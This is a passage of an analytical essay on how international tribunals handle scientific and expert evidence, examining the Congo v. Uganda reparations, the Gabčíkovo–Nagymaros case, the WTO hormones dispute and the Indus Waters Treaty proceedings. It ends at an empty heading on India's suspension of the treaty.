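Uganda's fear about the burden of proof was also largely unfounded. The judges dismissed Congo's claims for 2,000 dead soldiers, military property and its national electricity company because a government should have records of such things. They relaxed the rules mainly where the war had made evidence hard to collect.

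This is a better defense of using a global sum than of not explaining how the Court calculated it. The judges could have given rough estimates of the number of victims and the value of each kind of harm, and warned that they were uncertain. Governments could then have disputed the assumptions in later cases. That matters because the Court's methods may influence future claims arising from armed conflict, as *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v. Uganda* suggests.

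A global sum also works only because money is divisible. Judges unsure whether 10,000 or 15,000 people died can choose an amount that reflects their doubt. A court deciding whether a treaty condition has been met cannot do this, because the condition either holds or does not. It would have to rely on the burden and standard of proof.

The Court's own instructions caused some of the trouble. It asked for a "global estimate" of civilian deaths "due to the armed conflict", without asking how many were Uganda's responsibility. Guha-Sapir provided such an estimate, and the judges found that it did not identify the deaths Uganda had caused. For natural resources, they had asked separately about Ituri and about looting by Ugandan forces elsewhere, so Nest could build that distinction into his calculations. The judges might have received a more useful answer on deaths if they had drafted that question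 as carefully, or sent it back to the experts once they saw the problem. They had time to send it back, since the report arrived four months before the hearings and more than a year before the judgment.

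## Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros: whether new scientific findings can end a treaty obligation

The main question in the ICJ's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997) was whether a treaty was still in force, so the Court could not choose a middle figure as it could for the damages in *Congo v. Uganda*. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to dam the Danube, and Hungary later argued that the danger to the environment released it from the treaty. The Court held that the treaty was still in force, without deciding which side was right about the danger.

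### The dams and the diversion

The treaty of 16 September 1977 provided for two sets of locks and power plants between Bratislava and Budapest. Hungary and Czechoslovakia would run them as a single system and share the costs and electricity equally. A dam at Dunakiliti in Hungary would divert water into a canal through Czechoslovakia to drive a 720-megawatt plant at Gabčíkovo. A smaller plant would stand downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary.

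The engineers planned to store water behind Dunakiliti and release it through the Gabčíkovo turbines when electricity demand peaked. The Nagymaros dam would even out the surges. The old riverbed would receive as little as 50 cubic metres of water a second (m³/s), or 200 in the growing season if needed. Hungary came to fear that this would lower the groundwater in the Szigetköz, the plain on its side of the river. It also feared that the Nagymaros dam would erode the riverbed downstream and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

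Three articles of the treaty required the two countries to protect water quality, nature and fishing. The articles left the means of protecting water quality and nature to a joint technical plan, which the governments often amended. The treaty had no provision on how either country could leave.

In 1983 Hungary asked to slow the work down, mainly for economic reasons, and in February 1989 the two governments agreed to speed it up again. Three months later, after intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros. In June a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported that the risk was unacceptable, although it was not certain that harm would follow. Hungary abandoned Nagymaros in October.

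By then the Gabčíkovo dam was about 85 per cent complete. Czechoslovakia decided to finish the project alone under a plan called Variant C, which moved the diversion upstream to Čunovo, where it owned both banks. It started building in November 1991. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it would end the treaty on 25 May. In October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and sent 80 to 90 per cent of its water into the canal.

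The treaty had no jurisdiction clause, so the case reached the Court only because Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken over Czechoslovakia's part in the project, signed a special agreement in 1993.

### Necessity and the danger to the river

Hungary's main defence for stopping work was a "state of ecological necessity". In international law, necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation in an emergency. The Court took the conditions for necessity from a draft by the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepares statements of international law, and held that a state must meet all of them.

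| Condition | The Court's answer for 1989 |
|---|---|
| The state was protecting an essential interest | Yes, the environment of the region |
| A grave and imminent peril threatened that interest | Not sufficiently established |
| Breaking the obligation was the only means of protection | No, Hungary had other means |
| The breach did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state | No need to decide |
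| The state had not contributed to the necessity | Hungary had contributed |

The science mattered most for the second condition. The Court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable, but held that serious uncertainty about a peril does not prove that one exists.

Both governments filed what the Court called "an impressive amount of scientific material", and several of their scientists, including Howard Wheater for Hungary, addressed the judges as expert counsel. The judges also spent four days at the river, the first site visit in the Court's history. But in paragraph 54 they said they did not need to determine which view was "scientifically better founded".

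The judges could say this because Hungary's own experts were so uncertain. The Academy's report stated that the environmental effects "cannot be evaluated" and that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of measurements after Gabčíkovo was finished. The judges could accept the whole report and still not find a certain and inevitable peril in it.

The Academy's remark also shows how hard this test is to meet. Hungary could not prove the peril without measurements it could get only by finishing the project it thought dangerous. If a state has to complete a project to learn whether it is dangerous, the damage may be permanent by the time it knows.

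Necessity would not have ended the treaty in any case. The Court held that necessity only excuses a state for not performing a treaty while the emergency lasts. The treaty may lie "dormant", but the duty to comply revives when the emergency ends.

### Fundamental change of circumstances

Hungary needed another ground to end the treaty. One it relied on was Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main treaty on how states make and end treaties. The convention did not apply directly, because both countries ratified it after concluding their 1977 treaty, but the Court treated Article 62 as largely reflecting customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

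Under Article 62, a state may end a treaty because circumstances have changed only if:

- the change is fundamental and the parties did not foresee it;
- the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
- the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

A state also cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty.

Hungary pointed to the end of communism, the project's falling profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. In paragraph 104 the Court rejected these grounds, separately and together. It found that politics and the economic system were not closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose, and that profits had not fallen far enough to transform the obligations. The Court did not consider the new environmental knowledge "completely unforeseen", and the treaty's three environmental articles let the parties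 take account of it.

The Court's point about foresight is weak. Governments that promise to protect water quality no doubt expect to learn more about water, but they do not necessarily foresee what they will learn. If later studies had proved that the dams would ruin Budapest's wells, the officials who signed the treaty in 1977 would surely have been surprised. On the Court's reasoning, a general environmental clause could defeat almost any claim based on new environmental findings.

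The Court's other point is more convincing. If two governments can redesign a project as they learn more, new findings need not transform their obligations. But both governments must agree to the redesign, and the Court said that this required "a mutual willingness to discuss in good faith".

The Court also rejected Hungary's remaining grounds. The treaty had not become impossible to perform, since the parties could still adjust it by negotiation. Variant C broke the treaty only when Czechoslovakia diverted the river in October 1992, so Hungary's notice, given five months earlier, was premature. The Court added that Hungary had prejudiced its right to terminate by breaking the treaty first.

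The Court held by fourteen votes to one that Hungary had no right to stop work, and by eleven to four that its notice of termination had not ended the treaty. At least two of the four dissenters had reasons unrelated to the science. President Schwebel thought Czechoslovakia's breach was already under way when Hungary gave notice, and Judge Rezek thought both countries had abandoned the treaty by their conduct.

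### What the Court ordered

The judges did not make Hungary build the Nagymaros dam. Both countries had in effect given up the daily surges, so the dam no longer had a purpose. The judges also did not order Slovakia to demolish the works at Čunovo, although putting them into operation had been unlawful.

The Court ordered Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith on how to achieve the treaty's aims, but left the result to them. Unless they agreed otherwise, they were to run the remaining works jointly and compensate each other, though the Court suggested cancelling these claims. They also had to "look afresh" at how the Gabčíkovo plant affected the environment, using current standards, and find a satisfactory solution for how much water to release into the old riverbed and side channels.

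The Court encouraged the two governments to accept help from a third party, and said that their readiness to do so would be evidence of good faith. Such help had not been enough in 1993, when experts chosen by the European Commission recommended temporary measures but the governments could not agree on them. It took them until April 1995 to settle on a yearly average flow of 400 m³/s for the old riverbed, eight times the minimum in the original plan. The arrangement was to end 14 days after the judgment.

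### What became of the negotiations

The special agreement allowed either country to return to the Court if they had not agreed within six months on how to carry out the judgment. They soon initialled a draft framework agreement, and Slovakia's government approved it in March 1998. According to Slovakia, Hungary postponed its approval and then disavowed the draft after a change of government. The ICJ press release *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1998) records that Slovakia asked for an additional judgment that September. Slovakia wanted the Court to require a framework agreement by January 1999 and a final treaty in force by the end of June 2000.

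The Court never gave that judgment. The two governments resumed talks, and almost 19 years later Slovakia withdrew its request without objection from Hungary. Both countries kept the right to ask again, according to the ICJ's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (2017).

Hungary and Slovakia were still arguing about water in August 2026. The Danube was very low and Hungary's Paks nuclear plant was in difficulty, so Hungary asked Slovakia to release more water from Gabčíkovo. Slovakia's environment minister, Tomáš Taraba, refused. He said that Slovakia could not spare more water and that the 400 m³/s it was already supplying was its international commitment, according to the Slovak news channel ta3 (*Nízky Dunaj vyvoláva spor*, 2026).

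That is the same figure as in the 1995 agreement, so a temporary arrangement made before the judgment seems to have become the lasting standard. But the 1995 figure was a yearly average, which does not by itself determine how much water Hungary should receive during a drought.

Slovakia plans to keep the Gabčíkovo plant running for a long time. On 31 August it signed a contract worth more than €465 million to replace the turbines over ten years, according to ta3's *Gabčíkovo čaká modernizácia za stovky miliónov, potrvá desať rokov* (2026).

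### Whether the Court was right to leave the science undecided

The judges were mostly sensible to leave the science undecided when they ruled on the events of 1989. They could assume that Hungary's Academy was right and still rule against Hungary, so they did not have to risk a mistake about how the river would behave.

But the judges did not keep entirely to this approach. They found that the evidence did not show a "grave peril" from the reservoir above Nagymaros. They also suggested that Hungary could have protected the riverbed near Budapest by regularly tipping gravel into the river, or could have treated river water for drinking. Both governments accepted that treatment was possible, though more expensive. The judgment cites no study on the gravel. Judging whether it would have protected the wells requires a river engineer's expertise, and neither side could cross-examine the other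 side's engineers. Pohja (2019) writes in *Expert Witnesses and the International Court of Justice* that hearing the experts as counsel mostly caused confusion.

When considering the future, the judges also found that, on the information before them, Variant C could both generate electricity economically and satisfy essential environmental concerns. This technical finding supported their decision to keep the works at Čunovo, but as evidence for it they referred only to "various parts of the record".

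The Court's restraint is harder to defend on the question of how much water Hungary should receive. In their special agreement, the two countries had asked the Court to determine their rights and obligations, and Hungary claimed half the river's natural flow. The judges could have appointed an expert to help them set a provisional figure, which would have applied until the countries agreed on another. Instead, they returned the question to the two governments, which had taken more than two years to agree on even a temporary flow.

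The Court is partly excused because the special agreement left the two governments to negotiate first over how to carry out the judgment. When Slovakia returned to the Court in 1998, it asked for deadlines and a duty to negotiate, but not for a figure. Much of the blame therefore belongs to the governments.

*Gabčikovo-Nagymaros Project Case Judgment* (Köböl-Benda, 2023) describes a 2022 conference in Budapest where lawyers returned to the problem. Philippe Sands, one of Hungary's lawyers in the case, said the arguments often rested on scientific findings that lawyers lack the knowledge to judge. Katalin Sulyok wanted the Court to give scientific arguments more weight, partly because environmental damage also affects people outside the two countries. Christina Binder thought a permanent joint commission could have helped the negotiations. CARU, the joint commission for the River Uruguay,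 at least gave Argentina and Uruguay shared measurements.

### If the treaty had named the facts

The Court relied on Article 62 and the other general grounds because the 1977 treaty had no clause on termination and the parties had "not … agreed otherwise". A treaty that named the technical facts that would end it would be such an agreement. A state relying on those facts would only have to prove them, without also showing an emergency or an unforeseen change.

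Suppose the 1977 treaty had allowed either country to leave if the dams would cut the yield of Budapest's wells by a fifth. The judges could not then have called the scientific dispute unnecessary to the case, because the effect on the wells would have been the legal question. They could still have avoided choosing between the experts by holding that Hungary had not proved its case. Given the Academy's doubts, Hungary would probably have lost in 1989 unless the treaty had put the burden of proof on Czechoslovakia.

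Article 62 would be a poor fallback for a state that could not prove the named facts, since the parties would clearly have foreseen them. It might help if scientists discovered something nobody had thought to list, but the 1997 judgment suggests the Court would be reluctant to accept that argument.

The date at which a court assesses the facts would also matter. The Court assessed the peril as of 1989 and the breach as of May 1992, although the plant had been running for almost five years by the time of the judgment. Under a treaty with conditions for ending it, such as those in proposals for exclusive AI development, a state that gave notice before the conditions were met could lose even if they were met by the time the judges ruled. The treaty could prevent this by requiring the court to use the latest evidence.

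## The hormones dispute: who must show that a sanction should end

In *Gabčíkovo*, Hungary ended a treaty and had to defend that decision afterwards. In the World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute over hormone-treated beef, by contrast, sanctions were still in force while the parties argued over whether they should end. The United States and Canada had lawfully imposed them on Europe until it corrected a fault in its law. Europe said it had done so, the other two disagreed, and the WTO had to decide which side should prove what. The main ruling is *United States* (2008), usually known as *Continued Suspension*.

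### How WTO panels consult scientists

A WTO panel normally consists of three trade specialists appointed for a single dispute. Under the agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a panel "should seek advice from experts" when a case raises scientific questions, whereas the ICJ "may" do so. The panel asks international organisations, and sometimes the parties, to suggest names. It collects each candidate's career details and declaration of interests, and the parties can object to candidates and comment on the draft questions. Panels usually appoint three to six experts, according to Al-Khasawneh and Simma. The experts answer in writing, then take questions from the panel and the parties at a joint meeting. A panel can also ask a group of experts for a single report, but the hormones panel preferred separate answers because it wanted to hear minority views.

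### The ban and the sanctions

From 1988, the European Communities (EC), which acted at the WTO for what is now the European Union, banned meat from cattle given any of six hormones to make them grow faster. The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and in 1998 the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels on points of law, ruled against the EC. WTO rules require a government to base such a ban on a risk assessment. The EC's studies showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body found that the EC had not done the work needed to justify the ban, but it did not find that the meat was safe.

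The EC had until 13 May 1999 to comply but kept the ban. Arbitrators put the lost trade at US$116.8 million a year for the United States and C$11.3 million for Canada. In July the WTO's members authorised both countries to retaliate up to those amounts, and each imposed 100 per cent duties on a range of European goods.

The EC commissioned 17 studies, and its scientific committee reviewed the evidence three times between 1999 and 2002. In September 2003 the EC adopted a new directive that permanently banned meat from cattle treated with one of the hormones, oestradiol-17β. The directive also provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five while the EC looked for more information. Importers still could not sell the beef, but the EC said the ban now had a proper scientific basis. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their duties.

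Each side then waited for the other to sue. Article 21.5 of the WTO's dispute rules provides a faster procedure for disputes about compliance, but the EC thought only the original complainants could use it, and they declined to. In November 2004 the EC started ordinary new cases against the sanctions instead.

The panel reported in March 2008 that the EC had still not complied, so the sanctions had not lapsed. It also found that the United States and Canada had broken the rules by judging the new directive for themselves. Böckenförde (2008), in *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, called these findings "bizarre and internally contradictory". All three parties appealed.

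### When a sanction has to end

Under Article 22.8 of the dispute rules, sanctions are temporary and must stop when one of three things happens:

- the government under sanctions removes the measure that broke the rules;
- it provides a solution to the harm the measure does to the other side's trade benefits;
- the two sides agree on a solution.

The EC argued that it had met the first condition by repealing the old directive, and that the WTO should presume it had acted in good faith. The Appellate Body rejected both arguments. Replacing one ban with another meets that condition only if the new ban complies with the original ruling and with WTO law, which the Appellate Body called "substantive compliance". Good faith does not establish compliance, because a government can sincerely try to follow the law and still get it wrong.

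If the two sides disagree about compliance, a panel has to decide, and the sanctions may continue in the meantime. Once the WTO's members adopt a finding of compliance, the authority for the sanctions lapses automatically.

Delay therefore hurts the government under sanctions. Suppose the EC's new studies had corrected the fault by October 2003, when the EC notified the WTO of the directive. The United States could still have retaliated at $116.8 million a year until the appeal ruling of October 2008, a total of $584 million, without breaking any rule. The Appellate Body reasoned that a government can retaliate only after winning a long series of proceedings, and the loser should not be able to undo that result by announcing that it has complied. This reasoning is persuasive only if a ruling on compliance comes quickly.

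The Appellate Body tried to speed things up by holding that both sides had a duty to seek a ruling. Either could start the Article 21.5 procedure, which goes to the original panel members where possible and is meant to take 90 days.

### Who has to prove compliance

According to the WTO report, much of the waiting came from a fear that whoever started the case would have to prove all of it. The Appellate Body therefore based the burden of proof on what each side was claiming, which side was in a position to prove it, and what was fair, regardless of who had sued.

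The EC, as the government under sanctions, had to show that its directive corrected the faults found in 1998. It had to describe the directive clearly and explain adequately how it corrected them, with enough evidence for a panel to rule in its favour if the other side did not respond. The United States and Canada had to prove everything else, such as a claim that the directive broke another WTO rule.

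This division answered two of the EC's objections to starting a case. The EC had complained that it could not be expected to identify every rule its own law might break, and now it did not have to. It had also worried that its opponents would refuse to take part, as the United States had once done in a dispute about bananas. The Appellate Body replied that a government that stayed away would risk losing its sanctions, because the panel would hear only the EC's account.

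The arrangement is sensible because the EC knew its own studies best and its opponents knew their own objections. But the Appellate Body described what the EC needed to show to win if unopposed, and did not say how convincing its evidence had to be once the other side had answered. Because the EC had to show that it had corrected the original faults, it would presumably lose if the evidence on that question was evenly balanced.

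The panel had handled the burden of proof differently. It first presumed that the EC had complied in good faith. Then, before examining the science, it declared that the United States and Canada had rebutted this presumption. It concluded that the two sides' presumptions had "neutralized" each other and that each side had to prove its own allegations. The Appellate Body could not tell from this which side had to prove what, and held that the panel had erred in law.

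### What a panel may ask about the science

The EC did not have to prove that the meat was dangerous, because the fault in 1998 had been the lack of a proper risk assessment. It had to show that its new assessment was good enough. The Appellate Body said that a panel must not make its own assessment or decide whether the government's is correct. It should instead ask four questions:

- What science did the government rely on?
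- Does that science come from a qualified and respected source? It may be a minority view, but it must be rigorous enough for specialists to regard it as legitimate science.
- Is the reasoning objective and coherent, and does the evidence support the conclusions?
- Do the conclusions "sufficiently warrant" the ban?

Experts can help with all four, but a panel should not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusions as the government. The ICJ later borrowed from this case law when it asked whether Japan's whaling programme was reasonable.

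The panel had instead summarised its experts' opinions and followed the majority, or the opinion it found most specific and best argued. The evidence on oestradiol-17β shows what went wrong. The EC's scientific committee had concluded that the hormone could damage DNA, and that nobody could therefore set a level below which residues were safe. The panel's experts disagreed about this:

| Expert | Opinion |
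|---|---|
| Boobis | There was no good evidence that the hormone damaged DNA in living animals |
| Cogliano | Both sides' positions on a safe level were assumptions that the evidence had not demonstrated |
| Guttenplan | The evidence of DNA damage had become much stronger; the EC had identified the potential harms thoroughly, though the evidence that they occurred was weak |

Cogliano's and Guttenplan's opinions suggested that the EC's view had some respectable support. The panel reported both men's comments on the EC's assessment but never explained why those comments did not help the EC. The Appellate Body held that the panel had in effect disregarded evidence that might have favoured the EC.

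Three of the experts, including Guttenplan, had also agreed that residues in the meat posed no appreciable risk of cancer. The Appellate Body said that it was not the panel's job to determine this. A ban could survive such testimony because WTO rules let each government choose its own level of protection, even one stricter than international standards, and the experts had agreed that nobody could guarantee zero risk.

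The test suits a treaty that lets each government choose its own level of safety. It would work badly if a right depended on a fact that must be the same for everyone, such as the number of trout in a shared lake. Northland and Southland could each produce a careful survey from a respected institute and disagree about whether the lake held 10,000 trout. Both surveys would pass the test, although only one could be right.

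### Experts asked to judge criticism of their own work

The panel had trouble finding experts. International organisations and the parties suggested 71 people, and 35 of them supplied career details and declarations of interest. Every candidate but one drew an objection from at least one party. In March 2006 the panel chose six.

The EC objected to two of the six experts. Alan Boobis was a toxicologist at Imperial College London, and Jacques Boisseau had directed the French agency for veterinary medicines. Both had served on JECFA, a committee that assesses the safety of additives and drug residues in food for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization. JECFA's assessments were the basis of international standards for five of the six hormones. Boisseau had taken part in its assessments of all six hormones, and Boobis in four. When JECFA reassessed three of them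 in 1999, Boisseau chaired the session and Boobis was one of two rapporteurs. The EC argued that JECFA's data were outdated and its method unsuitable for these hormones.

The panel defended its choice by saying that it needed people who knew JECFA's work well. It pointed out that JECFA reached its conclusions by consensus, so no single member was their author. It also said that scientists were used to reviewing work that contradicted their own.

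The Appellate Body objected that the panel had asked both men to evaluate the EC's risk assessment, which criticised assessments they had helped to make. It did not question either man's competence, and it said that experts could be expected to hold strong views. It also did not object to the funding Boobis had received from the drug industry, because the EC had shown no link with companies that made veterinary drugs or these hormones.

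This mattered because Boisseau used JECFA's limits as the benchmark, although the EC disputed JECFA's approach. He said that to demonstrate potential harm, the EC would need data showing that JECFA's acceptable daily intakes were not cautious enough and that people eating the meat could exceed them. When the United States asked at the joint meeting whether the evidence on the other five hormones was too thin for a risk assessment, Boobis replied that in JECFA's view "we had enough information to complete a risk assessment". Boisseau also answered 59 of the panel's 62 written questions and Boobis 45, while none of the other four experts answered more than 31.

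Under the Appellate Body's test, a panel must not appoint an expert if there are objective grounds for thinking that a connection is likely to affect that person's independence or raise justifiable doubts about it. The EC did not have to prove that either man was biased. The Appellate Body held that the panel had denied the EC a fair hearing and compromised its own independence. When Al-Khasawneh and Simma praised the WTO's use of experts eighteen months later, they cited this dispute as an example.

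The Appellate Body was right about the questions, but it gave panels little help in finding other experts to answer them. Canada had warned that excluding JECFA's members would greatly reduce the choice of experts. Only six available candidates had extensive experience of risk analysis, and at least one party had objected to each of them. The Appellate Body replied that such difficulties could not excuse an unfair procedure.

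A panel could deal with part of the problem by asking JECFA's members only to explain what JECFA had done, and asking other scientists to judge the EC's criticism of it. The ruling seems to allow this, since the Appellate Body objected mainly that the panel had asked the members about more than JECFA's own work. But in a very small field, there may be no other scientists to ask.

### Why the ban never got a ruling

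The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against both the permanent and the provisional bans, then considered whether it could decide for itself if the EC had complied. Because it heard appeals only on points of law, it could do so only if the panel's findings or undisputed facts gave it a sufficient basis. But the panel had asked the wrong question and relied heavily on two experts it should not have used, and the parties disagreed about much of the science. The Appellate Body therefore did not rule on whether the bans were lawful. It had no power to send the case back to the panel, so it recommended that the parties start the Article 21.5 procedure without delay.

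The ban and the sanctions stayed in place. According to a WTO news item (2008), the EC told other members that it was satisfied with the ruling, even though its exporters still faced the duties. Böckenförde noted that all three governments had declared victory, and asked why the Appellate Body had let an ordinary panel hear the case if compliance disputes belonged under Article 21.5. The objection is fair, but dismissing the case for that reason would also have left the scientific question unanswered.

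The parties settled the dispute by negotiation. In May 2009 the EC and the United States agreed that the ban would stay and that the EC would open a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, at first 20,000 tonnes a year. The United States reduced its sanctions and later dropped them. Canada made a similar agreement in 2011. The Office of the US Trade Representative's page *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* lists the case as concluded. The parties could settle without agreeing about the hormones because they could exchange market access for an end to the sanctions.

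A government in the EC's position would have a harder time in 2026, because the Appellate Body can no longer hear appeals. It needs three members for each case, but it fell below three in December 2019 and lost its last member in November 2020. The United States has blocked new appointments, complaining that the body exceeded its powers. According to Böckenförde, the United States had already criticised the 2008 report as judicial lawmaking.

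A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the WTO's members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. The United States could therefore keep sanctions on the European Union even after a panel found that the EU had complied. The EU and Canada can avoid this problem in disputes with each other because both belong to a group of WTO members that sends appeals to arbitrators instead, but the United States has not joined the group.

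## The Indus Waters Treaty: technical questions to an engineer, legal questions to a court

In the hormones dispute, scientists advised the panel of trade specialists that made the ruling. Under the Indus Waters Treaty, which India, Pakistan and the World Bank signed in 1960, an engineer rules alone on certain technical questions, and a court of arbitration decides other disputes. Having an engineer rule worked well in 2007, when India and Pakistan disagreed about the Baglihar dam. But since 2016 they have disagreed about which body should rule on two other dams.

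### Three ways to settle a disagreement

The treaty gave India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan the use of three western ones, the Indus, the Jhelum and the Chenab. The western rivers cross Indian-administered territory before they reach Pakistan, so India has to let them flow. India may still build run-of-river plants on them, which generate electricity mainly from the natural flow and store little water.

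Pakistan fears that India could use its dams to hold water back or release it suddenly. It says India cut off water to Pakistan's irrigation canals in April 1948. India has replied that this was a provincial dispute and that the water has never stopped since. The treaty reduces the risk through detailed design rules. Spillway gates, for example, must be at "the highest level consistent with sound and economical design", because low gates let the operator empty more of the reservoir.

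The Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025) sets out how the two countries settle disagreements about such rules.

| Body | Members | What it handles | Effect of its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent Indus Commission | One commissioner from each country | Any "question" about the treaty, before anyone else | Settles the question only if both commissioners agree |
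| Neutral expert | One highly qualified engineer | A "difference" on a list of 23 technical questions, such as whether a plant's design follows the rules | Binds both countries, and any later court of arbitration, on that point at that plant |
| Court of arbitration | Up to seven lawyers and engineers | A "dispute", including claims of breach and compensation; it can also order interim measures | Binds both countries |

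A neutral expert has much more power than a court-appointed expert, whose report the judges can set aside, as the ICJ did with some of the estimates in *Congo v. Uganda*.

### Baglihar: an engineer sets the numbers

India notified Pakistan in 1992 that it planned a 900-megawatt plant at Baglihar on the Chenab. Formal talks began in 2000 but failed, and Pakistan asked for a neutral expert in January 2005. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer at the Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. According to Water Power Magazine, Lafitte held five rounds of talks with the two governments and visited the site with them. He gave his decision on 12 February 2007, 21 months after his appointment.

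Pakistan objected to India's flood estimate, the spillway gates, the height of the dam, the amount of water it could store and the position of the turbine intake. Lafitte ruled on each point.

| Feature | India's design | Lafitte's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Largest flood the dam must handle | 16,500 m³/s | Correct |
| Gates on the spillway, which lets floodwater past the dam | Yes | Necessary |
| Level of the main spillway | 821 m above sea level | As high as sound design allowed |
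| Level of five lower outlets | 808 m | Acceptable, but preferably about 800 m |
| Freeboard (height of the dam above the full water level) | 4.5 m | 3 m |
| Pondage (water stored to meet changes in demand) | 37.5 million m³ | 32.56 million m³ |
| Level of the turbine intake | 818 m | 821 m |

The freeboard ruling shows the advantage of having an engineer decide. A court might have found that the dam was higher than the treaty allowed, but Lafitte could also say by how much. He worked out that minor changes to the spillway's shape would let it carry more water, so the dam could safely be lower. The treaty limits pondage to twice what a plant needs for its firm power, roughly the output it can guarantee when the river is low. Lafitte rejected both governments' pondage calculations and did his own.

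On the question of gates, Lafitte analysed 13,000 spillways worldwide and found that 89 per cent of those built for floods above 14,000 m³/s had them. This shows that gates are normal on large dams, but the treaty's test is whether conditions at the particular site make them necessary. Lafitte said they did at Baglihar, but the survey supports that only indirectly.

Both governments claimed to have won. The Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007) said that Lafitte had upheld the overall design, while Pakistan's water minister told reporters that Lafitte had found that it violated the treaty, according to Business Recorder's *Baglihar dam design violates treaty* (2007). Both claims had some basis, since Lafitte accepted India's flood estimate and gates but ordered changes to the freeboard, pondage and intake. India relied on his ruling when it finished the dam, so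 the procedure had settled the dispute.

Lafitte also had to interpret the treaty, and his interpretation later caused trouble. Silt gradually fills a reservoir, and one way to remove it is to lower the water so that the river washes the silt out through low outlets. At Baglihar, this would mean lowering the water each monsoon to about 17 metres below the top of the "dead storage", the part of the reservoir that the treaty says is not for operational purposes. Lafitte reasoned that "operational" meant generating power, whereas removing silt was maintenance, so India could lower the water for it.

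That is a ruling on the meaning of a word, although engineering practice influenced it. Lafitte thought the treaty should be read in light of new technical standards. Pakistan later complained that nobody had referred this question to Lafitte and that Pakistan had not had a chance to argue it.

### Kishenganga: the arbitrators disagree with the engineer

Pakistan raised the issue again over a 330-megawatt plant that India was planning on the Kishenganga, a tributary of the Jhelum that Pakistan calls the Neelum. The plant would divert water from the river into another tributary. In 2009 Pakistan's commissioner classed his government's objections to the diversion and the lowering of reservoirs as disputes for a court, and its objections to the pondage, intakes, outlets and spillways as technical matters for a neutral expert.

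Pakistan took the two disputes to a court of arbitration in May 2010. One of the court's seven members was the hydrologist Howard Wheater, who had spoken as expert counsel in *Gabčíkovo* and *Pulp Mills* but could help decide this case. In 2011 the arbitrators ordered India not to build permanent works on the riverbed that might prevent India from restoring the river's full flow. A neutral expert could not have issued this order, because interim measures are not on the list of technical questions.

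In February 2013 the arbitrators ruled that India could divert the water but had to leave a minimum flow in the river. They asked both countries for data and in December set the minimum at 9 m³/s. When less than that reaches the dam, India must release all the water that arrives. Either country may ask for a new figure once the diversion has been running for seven years. This is a sensible way to set a number that depends on uncertain science, and it is much more flexible than the ICJ's rules on revising a judgment.

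On reservoirs, the arbitrators contradicted Lafitte. They held that India may not lower the water into the dead storage except in an unforeseen emergency, and that silt build-up does not count as one. India asked them to clarify that the ban depended on whether other ways of controlling silt would work at a given site. They refused and said it applied generally.

The ban did not cover Baglihar, because a neutral expert's decision binds later arbitrators and this one, the court wrote, had "quite literally been realized in concrete". The ban also exempted other plants already in operation, and those under construction if Pakistan had not objected to their design. India may therefore flush silt out of Baglihar by a method the treaty forbids at Kishenganga.

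The two rulings conflict because lowering a reservoir is a maintenance technique that also gives India more control over the river. How to balance maintenance against control depends on what the governments agreed in 1960, and arbitrators are better suited to decide that than an engineer working on a single dam. But India also had a point, because how much harm the ban does depends on the site, and an engineer is the right person to estimate it.

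### Two bodies for the same dams

In August 2016 Pakistan asked for another court of arbitration. It challenged the pondage, intakes, outlets and spillways at Kishenganga and at Ratle, an 850-megawatt plant planned on the Chenab. It also challenged the freeboard at Ratle. Seven years earlier, Pakistan's own commissioner had classed most of these subjects as technical. In October India asked for a neutral expert to consider the same two plants.

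The World Bank, which helps to appoint both bodies, paused both requests in December 2016 and urged the governments to agree on a way forward. They did not, and in 2022 the Bank let both requests proceed. That October it appointed the engineer Michel Lino as neutral expert, and a week later the court of arbitration had all its members.

India argues that the treaty's procedures must be followed in order, so a technical difference has to go to a neutral expert before any court can hear it. It also says that the treaty does not allow two proceedings on the same issues. The Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) gives a similar interpretation of the text. Pakistan argues that the disputes are about what the treaty means, that their outcome affects every Indian plant on the western rivers, and that only a court can settle them.

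Each government also stood to gain from its position. By Pakistan's count, India has built, started or planned 201 projects on these rivers. A court's interpretation would apply to other plants as well, while a neutral expert's ruling would cover only two. India also had reason to prefer an engineer after Lafitte relied heavily on modern engineering practice.

The arbitrators unanimously decided in July 2023 that they could hear the whole case. They held that a government need not go to a neutral expert first, and that India could not stop a case already before a court by asking for an expert afterwards. The second point makes the order of the requests decisive, which encourages each government to file first.

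In January 2025 Lino decided that the points India had referred to him were on the treaty's list of questions for a neutral expert, although Pakistan had argued that none of them were. Both he and the court of arbitration had now accepted the case. The court's chairman, Sean Murphy, had suggested in 2023 that the two coordinate their work, but India objected and Lino thought it undesirable at that stage.

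India has boycotted the court of arbitration from the start and did not use its right to appoint two of the seven members. The other five include Al-Khasawneh, who criticised the ICJ's handling of science in *Pulp Mills*, and Wouter Buytaert, a hydrologist. They have sent India every document and taken its likely arguments from the records of the earlier cases, but those records contain no response to new evidence. Pakistan's delegation listed two specialists as "technical advisors and advocates", a role much like that of expert counsel, and India was not there to challenge what they said.

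### India suspends the treaty

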